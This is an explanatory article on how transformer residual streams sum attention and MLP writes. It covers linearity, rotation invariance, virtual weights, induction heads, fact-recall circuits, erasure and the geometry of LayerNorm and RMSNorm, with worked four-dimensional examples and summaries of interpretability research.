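# How transformer residual streams combine attention and MLP outputs: superposition, binding, normalisation and readout

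## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean that layers add to it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. In between, the network keeps a vector (a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers) for each position in the text. Each layer computes another vector of the same length for each position and adds it to the one already there. The running total is the *residual stream*.

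Everything one layer sends to a later layer must pass through this total, so it is a natural object of study for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Researchers want to know how the stream represents information. For example, after the model processes a sentence about a dog biting a man, the stream might hold only the separate concepts (dog, man, biting), or it might also record who bit whom. They also want to know whether the methods that decode the stream recover the information the model uses. Both questions depend on what the addition guarantees.

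### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an *embedding*, which the model learned in training. The stream at each position starts as the embedding of the token there. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position, while others supply that information inside the attention layers instead of adding it to the stream.

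The stream then passes through a series of blocks, usually dozens, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the *neurons*), and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector of the stream's length.

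After the last block, the *unembedding* matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a *logit*. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream and that token's vector. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as reading and writing. A layer's *read* is what it takes from the stream through its input weights, and its *write* is the vector it adds back. Real models also rescale the stream before each read. This step is called *normalisation*, and the formulas below leave it out.

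### The update and the sum

Call the stream after block $l$ $h_l$, with $h_0$ the embedding. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a block does two things in order:

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(h_{l-1})$$

$$h_l = h'_l + \text{MLP}_l(h'_l)$$

$h_l$ is $h_{l-1}$ plus the outputs of the block's attention and MLP layers. The prime indicates that the MLP reads the stream *after* the same block's attention layer has written to it, so the MLP can respond to what attention just added. This is the usual order, but some models differ. For example, GPT-J runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out, so no MLP can read a block's attention output until the next block.

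Substituting the formula into itself, block after block, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The final stream at each position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer at that position. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, so its final stream is a sum of 193 vectors. The number is higher if each attention head is counted separately, since an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

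The unembedding is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split each logit into one contribution per component, including the embedding. A model with no layers could predict only from the current token, so at best it would learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues find that the embedding's contribution often does something similar in models with layers, for example by raising the logit for "Obama" after "Barack".

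### An example with four numbers

In a transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream, a single block and no normalisation, the vector $u = (1,1,0,0)$ could be the unembedding vector of some token. The score along $u$ (the stream's dot product with $u$) would then be that token's logit.

| Term | Vector | Score along $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 1 |
| Attention write | (0, 2, 0, −1) | 2 |
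| MLP write | (3, 0, 0, −3) | 3 |
| Final stream | (4, 2, 0, −2) | 6 |

The score of 6 splits exactly into 1 + 2 + 3. The fourth coordinate starts at 2, drops to 1 and ends at −2, so the later writes more than cancel what the embedding put there. A write stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it.

The total also doesn't show which layer added what. If the attention layer had added (3, 0, 0, −3) and the MLP (0, 2, 0, −1), the final stream would be the same, and any layer reading it afterwards would behave identically. A researcher who has recorded each layer's output separately can produce the breakdown in the table, but the model's later layers receive only the total in the bottom row.

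### A sum of writes, but not a linear function

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure". This phrase is easy to misread, and John Hewitt asks in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* what the stream is linear with respect to. The stream is linear in the writes because it is their sum, with every weight equal to 1. It is not linear in the embedding or in the stream at any earlier layer, because each write depends nonlinearly on the writes before it.

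Suppose the MLP in the example has one neuron. The neuron computes the dot product of the stream with (1, 1, 0, 0) and replaces a negative result with zero, and the MLP then multiplies (1, 0, 0, −1) by that value and adds the product to the stream. After attention adds its output, the stream is (1, 2, 0, 1), so the neuron's value is 3 and the MLP adds (3, 0, 0, −3), as in the table.

Suppose we delete the attention write. This is an example of *ablation*, which means removing part of an activation (any intermediate vector the network computes) to see how the output changes. The score falls from 6 to 2, rather than to 4 as the table suggests, because the deletion also changes what the MLP writes. The neuron's input now contains only the embedding, so its value drops to 1, the MLP writes (1, 0, 0, −1), and the final stream is (2, 0, 0, 1). The attention write therefore contributed 2 directly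 and another 2 through the MLP, but the second 2 is counted in the sum as part of the MLP's contribution.

*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run of the model instead of removing it. If the attention layer writes (0, −1, 0, 1) on a different prompt, patching that write into the original run changes the stream before the MLP to (1, −1, 0, 3). The neuron's value and the score are then both 0. The score has fallen by 6, half from the patched write itself and half from the MLP's response to it. To measure only the direct effect, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the network fixed. Elhage and colleagues did a version of this in a small attention-only model by freezing every attention pattern at its recorded value, then replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs saved from an earlier run.

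In both cases the neuron stayed in the range where it behaves linearly, and the accounting of contributions was still wrong. The problem gets worse outside that range. Adding (−3, 0, 0, 0) to the stream just before the MLP lowers the score by 6, but adding twice that vector lowers it by 9, not 12, because the neuron's output has already reached zero. Hewitt's main case is this kind of intervention, in which researchers add a vector to the stream partway through to "steer" a model towards some behaviour. The added vector stays in the stream to the end, but every later write at that position may also change, and the architecture alone doesn't determine by how much.

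Hewitt goes further and argues that even a network with no residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the previous one, is "linear in its layers' outputs", with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others. If that is what deep linearity means, every network has it. This is correct, but the weights still matter. When all the weights are 1, an early layer's output is still present in the final sum and one can compute its direct contribution to the logits, whereas an output with a weight of 0 makes no direct contribution.

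Hewitt's note also says that an MLP write isn't even linear in the MLP's own neurons, because a normalisation step follows the second matrix. This doesn't apply to most current models. Ferrando and colleagues describe modern models as normalising *before* each layer. Where that is the only normalisation, an MLP write is exactly a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by its neuron's value.

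Hewitt's practical conclusion still holds. Adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, perhaps because residual connections make functions of that kind easier to learn. This is an empirical finding about trained models, so each method that relies on it needs its own evidence.

### Features, directions and the choice of axes

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent, such as the text being in French or the current word being the subject of its sentence. (Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the geometric structure that represents the property.) A *direction* is a unit vector in the stream along which a model may write or read a feature. The vector $u$ in the example has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its direction is $u/\sqrt{2}$, but the example uses $u$ to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

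The architecture gives no reason to expect each of the stream's coordinates to stand for one feature, with coordinate 417 meaning "French", for example. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no *privileged basis*, meaning that its coordinate axes are no more special than any other set of perpendicular axes. If we turn the first two axes in the example by 45 degrees, the final stream becomes roughly (4.24, −1.41, 0, −2) and $u$ becomes roughly (1.41, 0, 0, 0), but their dot product is still 6. If the neuron's input and output weights turn in the same way, it computes the same value and writes the same vector, expressed in the new axes.

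*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a whole transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the logits. Rotating the embeddings and every layer's output matrix rotates the stream. Applying the reverse rotation to every layer's input matrix and to the unembedding undoes this, so each layer reads exactly what it read before. All the layers must share one rotation because they add to the same stream.

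Normalisation complicates the proof a little. RMSNorm, the common form, divides the stream by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. But it usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the *gain*, and the result of that step depends on the choice of axes. Folding the gain into the input weights that follow removes this dependence without changing the output, and the stream can then be rotated. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights as well.

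Ashkboos and colleagues used this result to shrink models. They rotated a model's stream so that its main axes of variation lined up with the coordinates, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. This removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while preserving 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

Rotating the residual stream's coordinates preserves lengths and angles, so the angle between two feature directions is a real property of the model even though the coordinates are arbitrary. These angles matter for *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The freedom to rotate doesn't extend to the inside of an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the function the MLP computes. A single neuron is therefore at least a sensible candidate for a meaningful unit, unlike a single stream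 coordinate.

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This doesn't quite fit the theory, because if the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

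They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, but the outliers stayed. They then randomly rotated the trained model, and its loss (its average prediction error, about 3.02) barely changed, so the finished model doesn't depend on its axes. Finally, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. When all the layers shared a single rotation, the outliers appeared instead in the coordinates the layers used for their computation.

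That left the training procedure as the most likely cause, in particular Adam, the standard optimizer, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special. This explanation was provisional. A follow-up experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in a model with 12 million parameters, and the privileged basis disappeared. The model was tiny, but the result is what one would expect if Adam is responsible. So the "no privileged basis" claim holds for what a transformer can compute, but the coordinates of a trained model may still reflect how it was trained.

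### Models that change the addition

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper, builds on hyper-connections, an earlier design that keeps several parallel streams per token and mixes them at every layer with learned matrices. When the update is unrolled, each earlier write is multiplied by a product of mixing matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters, these products amplified signals by factors of up to 3,000. To fix this, *mHC* makes the entries of each mixing matrix nonnegative and every row and column sum to 1. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so each layer still adds its write to the average, scaled by a learned factor. DeepSeek V4 uses this design, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form with four streams.

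Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) introduced in July 2026, uses *attention residuals*, a bigger departure. Here the input to a layer is a weighted mixture of the embedding and earlier outputs:

$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier layers' outputs, and the weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ depend on the token and on the layer doing the reading. A standard transformer sets every weight to 1. In the full version of the scheme, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out, no single running total exists, since each layer reads its own mixture. A cheaper version groups layers into blocks and keeps ordinary addition inside each one. Ablation and patching need some adjustment for designs like these, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) has begun to adapt them to models with several streams.

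## What do attention layers and MLP layers each write, and how do later layers use it?

Attention heads mostly copy information from one position to another, and MLPs mostly compute new information from what has arrived at a position. In trained models, some attention heads also supply facts of their own, and others delete what earlier heads wrote.

### Inside one attention head

Call the stream at position $i$ $x_i$. A head multiplies it by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a *query* and by another matrix $W_K$ to get a *key*. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of the query at a target position and the key at a source position is a score, and a softmax turns the scores for each target into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. A third matrix, $W_V$, compresses each source's stream into a short *value* vector, and a fourth, $W_O$, expands the weighted average of the values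 back to the stream's full length:

$$\text{write}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that these matrices always act in pairs. The *query-key circuit*, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head takes information from. The *output-value circuit*, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from those positions and the directions in which it writes the copy. For a fixed attention weight, the source position's contribution does not depend on the target position.

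This separation causes errors in models with a single attention layer. A head may learn to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the source is "keep", and the target word ("in" or "at") affects only how much weight "keep" gets. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

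The output-value circuit also limits what a head can write. Everything the head copies passes through its short value vector, so $W_O W_V$ has low rank and the head's writes can't span more dimensions than that vector has. GPT-3's stream has 12,288 dimensions and each head's value vector has 128, so each head writes to a subspace with about 1% of the stream's dimensions. Two heads can easily write to subspaces that barely overlap.

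A head whose value vector has one number could have produced the attention write in the four-number example, (0, 2, 0, −1). Suppose the head reads only the third coordinate and puts equal weight on two source positions, whose streams are (3, 0, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 0). The values are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and the head writes 1 × (0, 2, 0, −1). Nothing in the sources' other three coordinates reaches the target. This head can only write multiples of (0, 2, 0, −1) on any prompt.

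### Virtual weights

If an earlier layer writes to the stream through its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later layer reads from it through its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ gives the earlier layer's effect on the later layer's input, as if the two were directly connected. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product *virtual weights*. They exist for every pair of layers, however many others lie in between.

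In the example, the MLP's neuron had input weights (1, 1, 0, 0). Their dot product with (0, 2, 0, −1) is 2, so the virtual weight from the head to the neuron is 2. The head contributed 2 of the neuron's value of 3, and the embedding contributed the other 1. A neuron with input weights (0, 1, 0, 2) would have a virtual weight of 0. It reads the same two coordinates that the head writes to, but their contributions cancel.

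A later head can read an earlier head's write in three places: its queries, its keys or its values. For the keys, Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of the connection as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the two circuits' matrices, the superscripts refer to the later and earlier head, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. Most pairs of heads in their small models scored below random, which suggests that most heads largely ignore each other.

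Virtual weights describe which connections between layers are possible, but a large virtual weight doesn't show that the connection matters on real text. The earlier head may rarely be active on inputs where the later head would use its output, or a layer in between may cancel that output. Determining whether the connection matters requires experiments on a running model.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of two heads working together is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name occurs twice in a text. At the second "D", the model should predict "urs".

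At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from it. The head's keys read the subspace that the first head wrote to, so the best match is the position whose *previous* token was "D", which is "urs". The induction head's output-value circuit then copies "urs" to the current position and raises the logit for "urs".

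One head can't do this alone, because without the first head's write, nothing at "urs" would indicate what came before it. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would see the induction head attending to the right place and might miss that it depends on another head.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right positions. They later found a bug in the code that measured connections between heads. The corrected figures still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is a little more complicated than the minimal one.

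### The MLP as a sum of neurons

In symbols, an MLP's weighted sum of fixed vectors is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, $v_i$ is its output vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a memory: each $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and $v_i$ is the value stored under it.

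Researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as fragments about television shows.

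The evidence on the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding to find its top-scoring token, then checked whether that token came next in the neuron's top fragment. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. So even on this account, an MLP usually writes a blend of many entries.

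A follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), examines whether output vectors favour groups of related tokens instead of single ones. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the other model the figures were 55% and 23%. The random baseline matters because people are good at finding patterns in lists of words. When the researchers increased the weight of ten hand-picked output vectors in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half, so some of these vectors affect what the model writes.

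Many current models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's value is the product of two reads of the stream, but the MLP still writes a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The idea that a neuron is a memory entry with a clear meaning has less support. In a 2023 update to their paper, Elhage and colleagues cite evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. This is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new dictionary of directions to replace the neurons. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this improves interpretability less than one might think.

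### Recalling that Michael Jordan plays basketball

A model needs both attention and MLP layers to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 facts of many kinds in each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked more closely at a narrower task, recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B. The athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the team kept only those whose sport the model already got right.

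The token "Jordan" alone doesn't identify the athlete Michael Jordan, so information about "Michael" has to reach the same position. Attention heads in Pythia's first two layers (layers 0 and 1) copy it there. Google DeepMind's team could replace the attention outputs at the name from layer 2 onwards with their averages and lose little accuracy. For two-token names, the combined representation was close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last.

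MLP layers at "Jordan" then add facts about him to the residual stream. In Pythia, mainly MLPs 2 to 6 do this. After layer 6, a linear readout of the stream at "Jordan" gives the correct sport about 90% of the time. The readout worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only an athlete's name, so the question hardly matters at this stage.

Geva and colleagues found the same pattern for other kinds of facts. They read the top 50 vocabulary tokens out of the stream at the subject's last token and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Deleting the writes of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while deleting attention writes cut it by less than 30%.

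The model predicts the sport at the last token, "of", so information about the sport still has to reach that position. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify what is being asked, also lowered the probability, but in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the question before it receives the answer. In 68% of the queries, at least one attention layer's write at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP layers.

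In Pythia, one head in layer 16 does much of this by attending from "of" to "Jordan". A Google DeepMind team multiplied the head's output-value circuit by the unembedding vectors of the three sports to get the virtual weights from the stream at "Jordan" to the logits. When they used this product in place of everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, it still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they also removed the earlier context and the later attention writes at the name, accuracy was 94%, or 85% if they stopped the lookup after layer 6. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time.

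The evidence for this circuit is unusually good for a language model, but the division between MLPs that store facts and attention that retrieves them doesn't hold everywhere. For about 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights map the subject to the answer, so attention heads store some associations too. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose outputs add up. Some heads write facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the question, while others raise the score of every answer of the right type, such as every sport. Both kinds raise the score of "basketball". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen-based models. These results all concern facts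 learned in training, and tracking who owns what in a story the model has just read is a separate problem.

### How the lookup spreads across neurons

MLPs 2 to 6 find Michael Jordan's sport from an input that is roughly the sum of two name vectors, one for "Michael" and one for "Jordan". Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that shouldn't lead the model to output "basketball" for a Michael Duncan. A purely linear readout that responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must also respond to at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". To avoid this, the MLPs need to compute something like a logical AND of "Michael" and "Jordan".

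A single neuron can compute an AND, so the simplest theory is that a number of neurons each detect a full name and write out everything the model knows about that person. Google DeepMind's team tested several predictions of this theory, and they failed:

- The five MLP layers should work independently, but blocking the paths between them damaged the model's answers. They build on each other's writes.
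- The same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team took nine facts and measured how much each depended on each neuron. There was almost no correlation between facts, except between two that were both years (his NBA draft and an Olympics).
- The neurons that feed the layer-16 head should compute the AND themselves. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the AND-like response arose in that neuron, and the rest was already present in its input.

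A second theory is that early MLPs scramble each name into a code nearly orthogonal to the code for every other name, even when the names share a token, and later MLPs look up the code. The early layers do break up the simple sum, as this predicts. But if they only scrambled names, the sport would be unreadable from the stream until the lookup began. Instead, the readout improves fairly smoothly from layer to layer, so the strong form of the theory is false. A weaker form, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, is hard to rule out.

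The team did find one neuron in layer 5 that was recognisably about baseball. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time, and replacing its value with the average noticeably worsened predictions for baseball players. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

Google DeepMind's team thought it had mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal, which was to explain fully how these layers work. The task itself may be the reason. Hardly anything about the name "Tim Duncan" indicates basketball, so a network that has to memorise thousands of such pairs has little structure to exploit, and nothing in particular pushes it to store them in a way that people can follow. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed MLPs that store a chosen list of facts. This shows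 that an MLP can serve as a fact store, but they too describe the mechanism in trained models as unclear.

### Erasure

Halfway through a 50-layer model, roughly 100 times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions, so space is limited. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space by reading an earlier component's output and adding its negative. They noticed neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would have this effect.

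Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They tracked how much of a head's write $b$ remained in the stream $a$ at each later point, using the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when all of $b$ is there and 0 when none of it is. For one head in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention layer in layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 90% of the first head's write.

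The six later heads' outputs might have opposed the first head's write by coincidence. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that write from the input to the six heads' value matrices and left everything else unchanged. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had been responding to the write itself and erasing it.

Erasure can make *direct logit attribution*, which splits each logit into one contribution per component, misleading. If one head adds 5 to a logit and later heads erase 4.5 of it, the method shows a large positive contribution and a large negative one, although the net effect is small. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method showed the layer-0 head favouring "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its measured contribution stayed the same, so it can't have depended on the information in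 the prompt. The same test sharply changed the contributions of other heads that had large measured contributions.

The study covers one head in a small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is in large ones. Erasure also doesn't make the write useless, since layers 0 to 2 could read it before it disappeared.

### Attention and MLP writes at different depths

Several papers from 2026 examine how attention and MLP writes change over a forward pass. The most detailed is *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026), which covers eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer, they trained a map that predicts the model's output from the stream at that layer, then compared the directions that neighbouring layers' maps relied on most. The similarity rose in the early layers, levelled off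 and fell near the end, so they divided the forward pass into three phases.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Dimensions in use | Length of MLP writes compared with attention writes | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Increasing | 2.4 to 3.2 times in Qwen2.5; closer to equal in OLMo2 | Adding several candidates for the next token |
| 2 | 59% | Stable | More balanced | Raising one candidate above the others |
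| 3 | 21% | Concentrating | MLP writes longer in both families | Aligning the winner with its unembedding vector |

"Dimensions in use" means the *effective rank*, a measure of how many directions the stream's vectors spread over. Deeper models had a longer second phase, while the first and third phases took up about the same number of layers in small and large models. If the proposed roles are right, the extra layers in deeper models mostly choose between candidates.

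This interpretation is very uncertain. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, as they didn't intervene on the models to test what each phase does. The evidence is weakest for the first phase. Their trained maps recovered the model's eventual top token from the earliest layers at 20% of positions or more, which they take as a sign that candidates are already in the stream. But the current token alone is often enough to guess the next one, so a trained map could achieve some of this even if the model hadn't seeded any candidates. The measurements of the writes themselves don't depend on this interpretation. Writes were nearly orthogonal to the existing stream at every depth, so most of what a layer adds is new rather than strengthening or weakening what is there. Their norms also grew much larger towards the final layers, which complicates comparisons between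 layers.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures the attention and MLP writes separately at one "bottleneck" layer in each of two models. Attention increased the effective rank by about 5% and the MLP reduced it by about 7%. Both changes had the same sign on all three datasets tested. This fits the idea that attention brings in varied material from other positions and the MLP condenses it, but the effects are small and the evidence covers only one layer per model.

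Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, intervened on a GPT-style model by switching off what attention brings in from other positions, from a chosen layer to the end. Predictions generally changed less when they started at a later layer, and they conclude that attention contributes mainly in early layers and MLPs then refine the result at each position. The smaller change is partly a product of the test, because starting later also removes fewer writes. The more informative finding is that tokens in the same prompt differed in how late they still depended on attention, so there is no single layer at which context gathering ends for every token.

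## What does normalisation do to the geometry of the stream?

Attention layers, MLP layers and the unembedding don't read the residual stream directly. Each reads a rescaled copy, while the stream itself carries on unscaled. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\text{Norm}(h_i))$$

where $F_i$ is an attention or MLP layer. Researchers call this arrangement *pre-norm*. The stream can grow longer with every write, but each layer still receives a vector of about the same length. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that normalisation reduced the spread of lengths (their standard deviation) by a factor of 10 to 100.

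### The shape of a normalised vector

For a stream $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the coordinates, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ in training. The constant $\epsilon$, usually 0.00001, prevents division by zero.

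Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split the fraction into two geometric steps. The first is a projection. After the subtraction, the coordinates add up to $\sum_i x_i - d\mu = 0$, so the vector is orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}$. In other words, subtracting the mean removes whatever part of the stream pointed along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. The second step sets the length. The projected vector has length

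$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2} = \sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

so dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, every vector ends up at distance 64 from the origin.

Riechers (2024) shows in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* that the gain then stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid and tilts the hyperplane, so the outputs are orthogonal to $(1/g_1, \ldots, 1/g_d)$ instead of $\mathbf{1}$, provided no gain is zero. The bias then shifts every output by the same vector. Because of $\epsilon$, the outputs lie just inside the ellipsoid's surface.

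The final stream in the four-number example was $(4, 2, 0, -2)$. Its mean is 1, so the centred vector is $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, with a standard deviation of 2.24. Dividing by the standard deviation gives $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$, which has length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. A gain of $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ would double the first coordinate to 2.68 and leave the others unchanged. The rest of the example uses a gain of 1 and no bias.

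Normalisation discards the stream's mean and length. For example, the streams $(5, 3, 1, -1)$ and $(8, 4, 0, -4)$ give the same output as $(4, 2, 0, -2)$. Gupta and colleagues point out that the gain and bias can't restore the mean and length, which vary from token to token, because the gain and bias are the same for every token.

RMSNorm skips the projection and the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

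In the example, RMSNorm divides $(4, 2, 0, -2)$ by 2.45. The result also has length 2, but it keeps its component along $\mathbf{1}$.

The missing projection seems to make little difference in large models. Gupta and colleagues found that streams were on average already nearly orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}$ in models trained with either kind of normalisation, as one would expect for an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The projection matters more in very small models. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight dimensions to find the most common token in a sequence, and it needed three times as many training steps without the projection. When they removed the rescaling from a small language model, about a third or more of the key vectors could never receive the highest attention score, whatever the query, because they lay inside the region spanned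 by the others. With rescaling, every key could receive the highest score. They expect both effects to be weaker in large models.

### Each write changes how strongly the others are read

The score along $u = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ was 6 without normalisation. With LayerNorm it is $(3 + 1)/2.24 = 1.79$.

Suppose another layer now adds $(4, -4, -4, 4)$. This vector is orthogonal to $u$, so without normalisation the score would still be 6. Its mean is zero, so centring still subtracts the same amount. But the centred stream is now $(7, -3, -5, 1)$, its standard deviation is 4.58, and the score falls to $(7 - 3)/4.58 = 0.87$. The new write roughly halves the earlier layers' contribution to the score without changing what they wrote. With RMSNorm, the score similarly falls from 2.45 to 1.28.

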